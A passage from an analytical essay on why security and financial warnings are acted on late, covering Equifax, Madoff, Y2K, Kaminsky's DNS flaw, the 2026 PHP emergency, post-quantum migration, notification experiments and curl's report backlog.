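Equifax accepted its warning within a day but failed to carry out the repair. The SEC had people working on Madoff for years but did not understand or believe the warnings it received. An accurate inventory and a longer email list would have helped Equifax a great deal, but they would have done nothing for the SEC, where Markopolos's memo reached the right people. The SEC needed someone among them who understood options, and a rule that examiners must confirm a suspected fraudster's trades with a third party.

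Both organisations also misread an empty result. When Equifax's scan found no vulnerable software, the staff took this as proof that there was none, although they had no way of knowing whether they had looked everywhere. When the SEC asked about Madoff's trades and learned that there were none, its staff treated the answer as uninformative, although the people who gave it kept the records and would have known.

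The third view is rather loose as a theory, because "the warning got lost" can mean either that a manager didn't forward an email or that an investigator read thirty red flags and dismissed them. Betts would attribute the second kind of failure to the reader's expectations, which distributing warnings better would not change.

### Whether anyone could have known at the time

Wohlstetter herself warned that signals look clear only after the event, when we know which ones to pick out. Kotz's staff already knew that Madoff was a fraud when they searched 3.7 million emails, and nobody has done a similar search for tips about managers who turned out to be honest. This problem affects judgements of old warnings more widely, but in these two cases some evidence comes from people who didn't know the outcome.

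TransUnion and Experian acted on the Struts notice in March, two months before the theft. Several private firms that had no power to demand documents looked into Madoff, found the same red flags as the SEC and decided not to invest. One anonymous informant told the SEC in October 2005 that he had withdrawn more than $5 million because of his suspicions. SEC examiners read the internal emails in 2004 and saw in them "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all". Staff twice drafted the letters that would have exposed him, so they had thought of the right check without hindsight.

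But many professionals trusted Madoff. On a trip to Europe in 2002, Markopolos met 14 French and Swiss private banks and funds, and all of them boasted about Madoff. Kotz's list of sceptical firms also leaves out firms that avoided an honest manager for similar reasons and missed a good investment. So it would be wrong to say that anyone competent would have seen the fraud, but anyone who had received those complaints and could write to the NASD should still have done so and read the reply.

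### What reorganising can fix

Betts doubted that reform could do much, because fixing one weakness tends to create another. A government that responds to every ambiguous sign exhausts its troops and loses credibility, as Israel found in 1973. If a government appoints an official to argue against the majority, colleagues soon treat the objections as a formality. Merging agencies so that one office sees all the information also removes the rivals who might have disagreed with it.

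The same objection applies to Kotz's proposals for the SEC. In September 2009 he was considering dozens, including recording why staff had or had not acted on each tip, having people who knew the subject review complaints, and interviewing the source of every credible complaint. All of these would take examiners' time away from other work. If most tips are wrong, as most flagged smart contracts were harmless, the interviews alone could overwhelm the office.

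His proposal to check a sample of trades with an outside body whenever there is a specific allegation of fraud is different. Betts was writing about the intentions of foreign governments, which even the people who hold them may not have settled. Madoff's options purchases, or the lack of them, were a matter of record, and so was the version of Struts on a particular Equifax server. When facts like these are available, an organisation can do much better by making somebody responsible for looking them up. Rajan's warning in 2005 was closer to the cases Betts had in mind. The central bankers at Jackson Hole heard it in person, and Kohn understood it well enough to write a careful reply, so better communication would not have changed the outcome.

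Betts's objection applies to some extent even to Equifax. After the breach, the company added the owners of its applications to the alert list. This fixes the step where the March notice stopped, but it also sends every future alert to more people, each of whom has slightly more reason to assume it is meant for someone else.

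## The view that we remember only the failures

TransUnion and Experian received the same notice about Struts as Equifax and began dealing with it that month. Hardly anyone remembers this, because no breach followed. Senate investigators described the two companies' responses only for comparison with Equifax's. The fourth explanation of late action is that people may respond to warnings tolerably well, and the evidence to the contrary comes from a set of cases that leaves out the successes.

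### Starting from disasters

People who write about ignored warnings usually start with a disaster and search backwards for someone who predicted it. This method finds only cases where a disaster followed a warning. It leaves out warnings that no disaster followed, disasters that nobody predicted, and cases with neither a warning nor a disaster.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
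| **Somebody gave a warning** | The DAO, Equifax, Madoff | False alarms, and true warnings that somebody acted on |
| **Nobody gave a warning** | Flaws that attackers found first | Nearly everything else |

Suppose engineers send software companies 1,000 warnings in a year, and 200 of them concern flaws that thieves would use if nobody repaired them. The companies repair 180 of these flaws in time, and thieves use the other 20. A journalist who investigates the 20 thefts finds an ignored warning behind every one. Her files would look the same if the companies had received only those 20 warnings and ignored them all, so she can't tell from the files whether the companies act on 90% of the warnings that matter or on none.

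This is selection bias. The journalist wanted to know how often action came after a warning, but she measured how often a warning came before a theft. Her files are still useful for working out how a failure happened, and the Senate used Equifax's files that way.

Hindsight bias affects how people read a case once they have chosen it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups different endings. He then asked how likely each ending had been, given only the earlier facts. People who had heard an ending rated it as more likely than people who had heard none. Someone who reads the ticketing engineer's email after the theft will find it more alarming than it looked in March.

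### The year 2000 and the prevention paradox

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so 1965 was 65. In 2000 such a program would calculate that someone born in 1965 was minus 65 years old. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971. The US Social Security Administration started work on the problem in 1989, and a 1993 *Computerworld* article by the consultant Peter de Jager, "Doomsday 2000", alerted many managers. Most of the repairs came in the late 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion.

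Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs had worked or had been unnecessary. The quiet night barely helps settle this. Suppose you had thought there was a 60% chance that unrepaired computers would fail on a dangerous scale, and that if they would, the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing it. The quiet night would then lower your estimate that the danger was real only to about 59%. If nobody had made any repairs, and there had been only a 5% chance of a quiet night if the danger was real, the same outcome would lower your estimate to 7%.

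People now call this the prevention paradox, because successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who coined the term, meant something different, that a measure can do a population a lot of good while doing very little for each person in it.)

The sceptics therefore looked for places that had made few repairs. The economist John Quiggin, one of the best-known critics of the spending, argued that countries and organisations that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less than the United States. Only 28% of American schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, but schools opened as usual in January.

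This is good evidence that Americans spent too much, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. Countries that spent little often relied less on old custom-built programs and more on packaged software, which its makers had already repaired for customers everywhere. Some systems that the repairs missed did fail. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield sent 154 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome because its computer had miscalculated their ages.

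The decision rule would have given different answers for these systems. If a shop's till prints the wrong year, someone can fix it in January, so L is tiny, but a laboratory has to fix its system before the first wrong result. Much of the $100 billion probably went on systems more like the till.

The warning about the year 2000 was also unusually easy to act on. Everyone knew the date, and anyone could test a copy of a program by setting its clock forward. In 1998 the SEC told listed companies to disclose how prepared they were, which gave their directors a personal reason to care.

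### Kaminsky's flaw in the naming system

The Domain Name System, or DNS, turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into a computer's numeric address. When an internet provider's DNS server doesn't have the numeric address, it requests it from the bank's server and stores the reply, often for a day. An attacker can send fake replies, hoping one arrives before the real one. In 2008 most servers accepted any reply with the right identification number, out of 65,536 possibilities. With 100 fakes per attempt, the attacker had about one chance in 655. If the attempt failed, the server stored the real reply, so the attacker had to wait a day to try again. At one attempt a day, reaching an even chance of success would have taken about 15 months.

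Early that year the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. He could ask the server for made-up names within the bank's domain, which it would have to look up because it had no stored answers for them. A successful fake reply could also include a false number for the whole domain. At ten attempts a second, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 45 seconds.

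Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, who had long been responsible for the most widely used DNS software, and on 31 March sixteen experts met at Microsoft to plan a repair. On 8 July Microsoft, Cisco and other vendors released fixes together. The fixes made servers send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of roughly 64,000 numbered channels, so an attacker would have to guess the port too. An attack that had taken 45 seconds would now take about a month of constant attempts, which somebody would probably notice.

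Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details until he presented them in August. Some publicly doubted that he had found anything new, and two of them changed their minds after he explained the attack privately. The details leaked on 21 July, and within two days people had published programs to carry out the attack. About a week later, an AT&T server in Texas became the first reported victim. Anyone who had installed the July fix was already much safer.

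Vendors coordinated this repair of a serious flaw before any known attack. But the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had been using random ports in his own DNS software since around 2000 to make forgery harder. Other vendors could have copied him eight years earlier, but they did not act until Kaminsky showed them an attack that took seconds.

### PHP in October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). The fullest account of its recent emergency is the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024 a developer fixing a problem found by an outside audit noticed another. If a web request hit its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave incomplete data behind and later treat it as valid. The security team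 suspected that an attacker could exploit this but couldn't work out how.

Every fix the team considered would have broken existing programs, made it easier to knock websites offline, or required changes to many extensions that outsiders maintained. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

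On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same cause, which OpenAI independently reported that day. The attack let someone run code on a server with default settings without logging in. Fixing the flaw immediately became the foundation's top priority, and its staff worked through weekends and around the clock. The PHP project released the repair on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. In the meantime the large web hosts received the fixes privately.

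Word leaked on 20 October, before the patches were public. Governments advised organisations that couldn't patch at once to consider taking their sites down. McElroy (2026), in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*, reported that the BBC and local councils also rushed to protect their services. Addison (2026), in *Websites around the world taken offline after AI finds ‘critical’ security flaw*, reported that the Finnish government's site was partly unavailable.

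Whether they acted before any mass attack depends on what counts as one. Amazon traced an attempt against its decoy servers to 17 October, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates mass activity to shortly after the release. However, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable machines but no wave of real break-ins. The most likely explanation is that many attackers tried and few succeeded, though Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls.

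By December people were having a smaller version of the argument about the year 2000. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the events of October had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Whittaker had expected a wave of hacks, and attributed its absence to both the private distribution of patches and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

I'd put the question differently for each site. Suppose a day offline costs a council £10,000 and a break-in would cost £1 million.

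Closing for the day is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%. With a leaked flaw, attacks already under way and no patch installed, a chance above 1% was a reasonable guess for a site that held people's records, but a poor one for a site with nothing to steal and a good backup.

The same events can also be told as a story of neglect. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) led with the maintainers' earlier knowledge. If thieves had robbed thousands of websites that week, the two-year delay would now be as notorious as Slock.it's assurance that no funds were at risk, even though the maintainers would have behaved the same way. They also resembled Slock.it in that one of their October fixes was incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

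### Replacing codes before anyone can break them

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer, which did not then exist, could break RSA. RSA is the best-known method of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Shor's method also works against the elliptic-curve codes that later became common.

Michele Mosca, another mathematician, gave a rule for when to start. Let x be the number of years a secret must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the codes, and z the years until somebody has the machine. It is already too late if

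x + y > z

because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. A hospital whose records must stay private for 20 years, and which needs 8 years to change its systems, should have started three years ago if the machine is 25 years away.

The US standards agency, NIST, asked for candidate replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. The government planned to finish moving its own systems by 2035. Some of the change was quick because a few companies control most browsers and large websites. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, reported in October 2025 that over half of its human-initiated traffic used the new key exchange. The switch to new digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, has been much slower.

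HAWK was a candidate for a new signature standard. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

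The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in his blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that this attack was easy to check because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys. Withdrawing HAWK also caused little disruption, because nobody was using it yet. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green argued that AI had become good at breaking codes at about the best possible time, while the world was still choosing new ones.

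Replacing codes already in use is far more expensive. On 2 December 2026 the US government urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, and eight large technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government before the public. Both companies brought forward the change to their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

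The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The US government received the findings privately, but everyone else had only a warning from two credible sources that were spending their own money to follow the same advice. In December it was too early to tell how many others would follow it.

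### Whether a warning or a demonstration moved people

| Case | Early warning | What came before the main effort |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | Bemer's article, 1971 | A fixed deadline, and tests anyone could run |
| DNS | Bernstein's precaution, around 2000 | Kaminsky's attack, 2008 |
| PHP | The developer's discovery, 2024 | Calif's and OpenAI's reports, August 2026 |
| Quantum-resistant codes | Shor's proof, 1994 | Theory for the standards, then secret AI findings for the speed-up in December 2026 |

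A demonstration clearly prompted action on DNS and PHP. In both cases the people responsible already had reason to worry but did the laborious work only after someone had shown them an attack. The first explanation fits the PHP case, since p looked low until August, but so does the third, because the team had tried and failed to choose a repair.

Quantum-resistant codes are the best counterexample to the idea that people need a demonstration before they act. NIST spent eight years choosing standards to defend against a machine that nobody had built. But that warning rested on a proof, which is much stronger than an ordinary warning and which few other fields can offer. The acceleration in December 2026 came from a different threat, which the new codes also happen to resist.

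Each of these efforts was under way before a large loss, so it is false that communities never act until an incident forces them to. It may still be true that communities seldom do expensive work in response to a warning alone. Four successes are no better a sample than four disasters, and they can't show how often communities act before an incident.

### A sample that would settle the weak claim

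The weak claim is that people act on warnings later than they should and do too little. Testing it requires a sample of warnings, whether or not an incident followed. A researcher could ask a few hundred software projects and companies for every security report they receive in a year, including the mistaken ones. Reviewers who don't know what happened next would estimate p, s, L and C from what each recipient knew at the time, and set a reasonable date for a fix. The researcher would then follow each report for perhaps three years and record when anyone replied, demonstrated the flaw, released a fix, installed it or used the flaw in an attack.

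Defenders should deliberately leave some decoy machines unpatched, with no real data on them. These decoys can show what attackers would have done if nobody had acted, which successful prevention otherwise keeps us from seeing.

The sample would have to be large. If attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws, 1,000 genuine reports would include only about 14 flaws that attackers used, which is too few to compare one kind of warning with another. A sample of 10,000 would include about 140.

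The existing records fall short in different ways. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy started from flaws that attackers had exploited, so their data, like the journalist's, leave out warnings about flaws that nobody exploited. Anthropic's ledger starts from warnings, but they all come from one sender. PHP's security team receives more varied reports, and somebody tries to reproduce each one before giving a verdict, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Between July and October the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Studying only the 15 would make the people who send warnings look much more reliable than they are.

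Finance has no equivalent of a decoy, since nobody can set up a fake bank and wait for a run. A regulator could still do the rest with its own files. The SEC could draw a random sample of old tips about fund managers, remove the names and outcomes, and ask experienced examiners which ones they would have pursued. The sample would include tips about honest managers as well as tips about frauds like Madoff's.

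## Which features of a warning get it acted on

Nobody has collected the sample that would settle the weak claim, but researchers have answered a narrower question by experiment. They scan the internet for thousands of computers with the same flaw, warn a random selection of the owners, and keep scanning to see who fixes it. Because the selection is random, the warned and unwarned owners should otherwise be much alike. The researchers also choose the cases before they know the outcomes.

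### Warnings about Heartbleed

In April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts much of the web's traffic, disclosed a flaw known as Heartbleed. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. Newspapers around the world covered it. Seventeen days after the disclosure, researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines that were still vulnerable.

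The team excluded devices that their owners probably couldn't patch, and machines registered to two organisations that didn't run them. This left 212,805 machines and 4,648 contact addresses. On 28 April, the team emailed a random half of the contacts a list of their vulnerable machines and a link to a guide. The other half got theirs on 7 May.

A day after the first emails, 20.6% of the warned contacts had patched at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of those who had not yet been warned. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the email had raised the number who acted by 47%. The second group caught up after getting its own email, and in the end about 57% of each group acted.

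This is surprising, because the email came after weeks of publicity. All 17 operators who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed and had acted on it. They mostly said that they didn't control the machines that were still vulnerable or that their own scans had missed them. They learned from the email which machines those were. Equifax's security staff needed the same kind of information in March 2017, when they understood the Struts flaw but didn't know that the dispute portal ran Struts.

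### Who gets the warning and what it contains

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) varied the warnings sent about three security problems: industrial control equipment that anyone on the internet could reach, servers whose firewalls were stricter on the internet's old addressing system than on its new one, and machines that attackers were already using to flood other networks with traffic. Some warnings went straight to the network's operator. Others went to the national computer emergency team of the country concerned, or to the American team with a request to pass them on.

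Warning operators directly worked best. Two days after the firewall warnings went out, 9.8% of operators who got a detailed email had fixed something, compared with 3.1% when the warning went to their national team and 1.4% when it went to the American team. After two weeks, directly warned operators were 2.4 times as likely as unwarned ones to have fixed a firewall, and three times as likely to have fixed control equipment. But no version of the warning got more than 18% of its recipients to act. Operators of machines used in flooding attacks ignored every version. They had received similar warnings before, and had not reacted when attackers used their machines.

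Detailed emails did more than 50% better than short ones in the first two days, but the gap then shrank until it could have been due to chance. Translating the emails into German or Dutch seemed to make them less effective, possibly because recipients suspected a scam when an American university wrote to them in their own language. Fewer than 60% of the operators who fixed anything fixed all their machines.

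*Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) reported a trial with more than 24,000 websites. Some ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. Others had publicly exposed the folder where Git, a tool programmers use, stores the full history of a site's code, sometimes including passwords. The same group had run a trial in 2016 with 44,790 sites. Most also had old WordPress flaws, but 925 had flaws unique to that site, which the researchers had discovered and the owners presumably didn't know about.

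| Flaw, and length of trial | Unwarned who fixed it | Warned who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 8 days (at least one machine) | 26.8% | 39.5% |
| Site-specific flaws, about a month | 2.2% | 8.6% to 16.8% |
| WordPress, about a month | 23.3% | 25.1% to 26.5% |
| Exposed Git folders, six weeks | 13.0% | 20.4% to 25.8% |
| WordPress, six weeks | 14.2% | 15.8% to 17.7% |

The ranges cover different channels or styles of message. Warnings made the largest relative difference to the site-specific flaws, which nobody would have fixed by accident. They made hardly any difference to WordPress, which mostly updates itself. The sites that had missed an update probably had nobody looking after them or reading their email, so better wording would not have helped.

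The trials disagree about reminders and intermediaries. In Li and colleagues' trial, a second warning sent after a month had no effect. In the 2018 trial, the first reminder prompted more owners to close their Git folders, and only the second had no effect. Warnings sent through intermediaries worked poorly in Li's trial, but in the 2016 trial they got the best result for the site-specific flaws, 16.8%. About half of the reports read through that channel went to one private, vetted community of network operators. An intermediary may help when its members already know one another and have the power to act, and otherwise just add a step.

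### Where the emails went

Stock and colleagues could track some of their warnings further than usual, because one version of the email loaded a logo from their server when opened. They sent this version to 1,548 sites with exposed Git folders. At least 490 opened it, 129 of those read the detailed report, and 96 of the 129 fixed the flaw. Of 2,370 WordPress sites, 642 opened the email, 96 read the report and 32 fixed the flaw. People who read about the Git problem usually fixed it, so most of the drop-off came before that step. Some owners of WordPress sites read the report and decided not to fix the flaw. Six of the 15 who later explained their decision didn't think a repair was necessary.

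The first difficulty is finding someone to warn. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes the search for reliable contacts among far more affected parties than before as a new problem for researchers. Stock's team looked up contacts by hand for 970 sites that had not reacted, and reached 364 of them by letter, phone, web form, social media or a newly found email address. Owners of 38 sites read the report, and 19 fixed the flaw. None of the reports sent to the newly found email addresses were read. The work took about 60 hours, or roughly three hours for each repair.

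Many owners also distrusted the message. In the follow-up survey, 14 people said the sender was unfamiliar or had no reputation. But a digital signature proving who had sent the email didn't help, and an earlier experiment that varied the sender had found that reputation made no difference to repairs. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments because 162 of its 193 respondents had read the report and fixed the problem. Their answers about trust may explain why they hesitated, but are less useful for explaining why other owners never acted.

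### Making it expensive to ignore a warning

The strongest results came from trials that changed what the recipient stood to lose. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) tested warnings on the owners of about 4,750 websites whose visitor statistics broke data protection rules. Across all versions of the warning, 56.6% of owners fixed the problem, against 9.2% of those who got no warning. The rate was 76.3% for a letter about the law from a legal research group and 33.9% for an email about privacy from computer scientists. These two warnings differed in medium, sender and subject, so we can't attribute the whole gap to fear of a fine. The problem was also easy to fix, so acting on the warning took little effort.

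An internet provider in the Netherlands cut customers off from most of the web until they dealt with a flaw in their equipment. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, compared this quarantine with an ordinary email among 1,688 customers. Among quarantined customers, 87% fixed the flaw, compared with 76% of those who got only an email, even though customers could release themselves from quarantine without fixing it. More than half of the customers who were not notified also stopped being vulnerable, because many of the flawed devices appeared online only briefly.

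People also respond well when the harm has already begun. Google tells website owners when intruders have taken over their sites, and 59.5% of the owners it notified in 2014 and 2015 cleaned up, across about 761,000 cases. Where Google could reach the owner directly, the share was over 75%. That is several times what warnings about a weakness alone achieved in most of the trials. But Google was also warning visitors away from these sites, so owners lost business until they acted, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the incident from the effect of that loss.

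### Proof of attack, and deadlines

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, allows a rough test of whether organisations respond to proof. Moody's, the credit rating agency, used data from the security firm Bitsight to measure how long organisations take to patch flaws. The median was 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Companies rated by Moody's took about 59 days to patch flaws that criminals had used for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays (SecureWorld, *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*).

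Organisations repair flaws about a fifth faster when there is proof of attack, and the difference is larger when the attack is of a particularly expensive kind. An earlier Bitsight study, from 2024, found a much wider gap, about 174 days against 621. The newer data cover only flaws disclosed in the previous two years, which leaves out the slowest repairs and probably narrows the difference. Neither study is an experiment. Attackers prefer flaws that many organisations have left open, so slow repair can be the reason a flaw gets onto the list, which would hide some of the effect of proof. But the listed flaws also tend to be serious ones that people would have fixed sooner anyway, which would exaggerate the effect.

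A 2021 directive required federal agencies to fix listed flaws by set dates but included no penalty for missing them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Bitsight found in 2024 that agencies bound by the directive were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet its dates. Deadlines seem to help even without a penalty, though federal agencies differ from private firms in other ways that might explain the gap.

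In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced the old rules with a directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the others, in effect advising them to ignore some correct warnings for now. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the agency linked the change to the number of flaws AI is finding and the speed of attackers.

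The list has grown too fast for many organisations to keep up. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, against 224 in 2025. CyberScoop reports Verizon's finding that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) argues that these figures reflect a growing workload rather than growing indifference. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion repair records and sells tools for the problem the article describes. Organisations closed more listed flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, and the median time from detecting one to closing it stayed at nine days. But the number of cases, counting every affected machine, grew from 68.7 million to 527.3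 million in four years. As a result, 35% were still open four weeks after listing, compared with 27% the year before.

Abbasi also gives a rare measure of how often organisations act on warnings alone. In 2025 they fixed 63.7 million cases before the agency had confirmed any attack, 30% more than in 2024, but the share of all cases fixed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. That share understates how willing organisations are to act early, because the agency lists some flaws on or soon after the day they become public, and nobody had a chance to fix those in advance.

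All of these repair times look slow compared with how quickly attackers move. The security firm Rapid7 found in the third quarter of 2026 that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Moody's puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation in 2025 at 44 days, and Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* puts it at minus seven, meaning that a typical attack came before the disclosure. The three firms study different sets of flaws, and a few attacks on very old flaws can raise an average a great deal, but all three figures are well short of 87 days.

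### False alarms

Researchers have used browser warnings about fraudulent or misconfigured websites to study how people get used to alarms. A browser checks a site's certificate, a file that proves the site is what it claims to be, and warns the user if something is wrong. Usually the owner has just let the certificate expire. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Joshua Sunshine and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people as they did tasks in a laboratory, including looking up their bank balance. With two common browsers of the time, 90% continued to the bank's site. The figure was 55% with a new Firefox warning that was harder to dismiss than the old one, and 45% with a warning the researchers had designed.

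Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which used records of more than 25 million warnings shown to ordinary people at home and at work. Users dismissed fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and about fake sites built to steal passwords. They dismissed 33% of the certificate warnings in Firefox but 70.2% of those in Chrome.

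So people paid most attention to the kinds of warning that were usually right. Repetition may explain part of the gap between the two browsers, because Firefox by default remembered a site the user had accepted, while Chrome repeated the warning. The laboratory figures may also overstate how often people ignore warnings, since participants in a university experiment have some reason to think their money is safe.

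Around three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, though the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004, controlling for their strength and other differences. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

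In a 2015 survey, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, but it is less clear why. People's impressions of how often the alarms were false didn't match the real rate and didn't predict what they did. If they were consciously discounting the warnings, their impressions should have predicted their actions.

The curl project had the same trouble in 2025. It had paid rewards for security reports since 2019, and for years more than 15% of the reports described a real flaw. That share fell below 5% when people began sending plausible nonsense written by AI, so the team had to read at least 20 reports to find one real flaw. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) and earlier posts on his blog describe the toll this took. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026 to remove the reason for sending junk.

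### Correct warnings that nobody has time for

From about March 2026, the reports sent to curl became much better, but the pressure on the team got worse. The reports were now long, detailed and mostly worth reading, and they arrived more than once a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them, his wife had begun to worry about his hours, and he was concerned about his teammates. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve flaws, a record.

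A warning's quality alone won't get it acted on if the recipients lack time. In a hypothetical project, volunteers have 100 hours a month for security and need 5 hours to check a report and another 15 to repair a real flaw. Even if every report describes a real flaw, they can check and repair only five a month.

| Month | Reports | Real flaws | Hours checking | Hours repairing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
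| Ordinary | 10 | 1 | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Many false reports | 20 | 1 | 100 | 15 | 115 |
| Many correct reports | 30 | 15 | 150 | 225 | 375 |
| The same, each with a demonstration and a tested patch (1 hour to check, 5 to repair) | 30 | 15 | 30 | 75 | 105 |

False reports push the team slightly over its limit, but correct ones need almost four times the hours it has. The decision rule treats each warning separately, which is a mistake for this team because repairing one flaw now means leaving another alone. C should therefore include the harm that the other flaw may do. A volunteer may sensibly skip a repair that would be well worth 20 hours in a quieter month.

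Project Glasswing put many maintainers in this position at once. Anthropic started it in April 2026, when it judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. The project's reports had most of the features a good warning needs. They named the flaw and the program, came from a credible sender and went to people who could change the code. By 2 November maintainers had replied to about 71% of the reports in Anthropic's ledger but released fixes for only 12%.

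The Heartbleed emails had the opposite pattern. Of the 2,308 contacts emailed first, only 59 sent a reply clearly written by a person, but more than half of the contacts patched something within weeks. OpenSSL's developers had already written the fix, so operators only had to install it. A maintainer who hears from Anthropic has to understand the flaw, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing. Many of Anthropic's reports were also recent, which explains some of the difference.

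Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, takes the harsher view that a stranger's report now adds little. Anyone can ask an AI model for a list of possible flaws, he argues, so the scarce thing is the judgement to tell which ones matter. He used to lead security for the programming language Go, and taught new colleagues to answer every report promptly because the sender was offering rare knowledge and keeping it secret. He had thought curl went too far when it stopped accepting reports for a month, but then found he had no argument against it. Others partly disagreed, including one reader who thought projects should invest in relationships with a few trusted researchers, which would let them again use a sender's credibility to decide whose reports to read first.

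The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* also cites curl's programme as one forced to close by its backlog, and describes a general problem of rising demand and flat capacity for repair. The abstract that Schneier shared calls for investment in automated repair, which would cut the hours in the last two columns of the table. Stenberg would settle for having the companies that use curl pay for more developers. He admits he is somewhat jealous of projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because the attention brought some of them money and full-time staff, while projects that had kept their users safe had no such claim to funding.

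### Seven features in six cases

We can score the six main cases on the seven features from the start of the discussion. PHP appears twice because its team received two warnings about the same underlying flaw.

| | The DAO | Equifax | Madoff | Rajan | Kaminsky | PHP, 2024 | PHP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names the system | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
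| Demonstration | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Credible source | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches someone with authority | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix or instructions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Time to act | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **What followed** | Wrong fix | No patch | No check of trades | Little change | Fixed | Stalled | Fixed |

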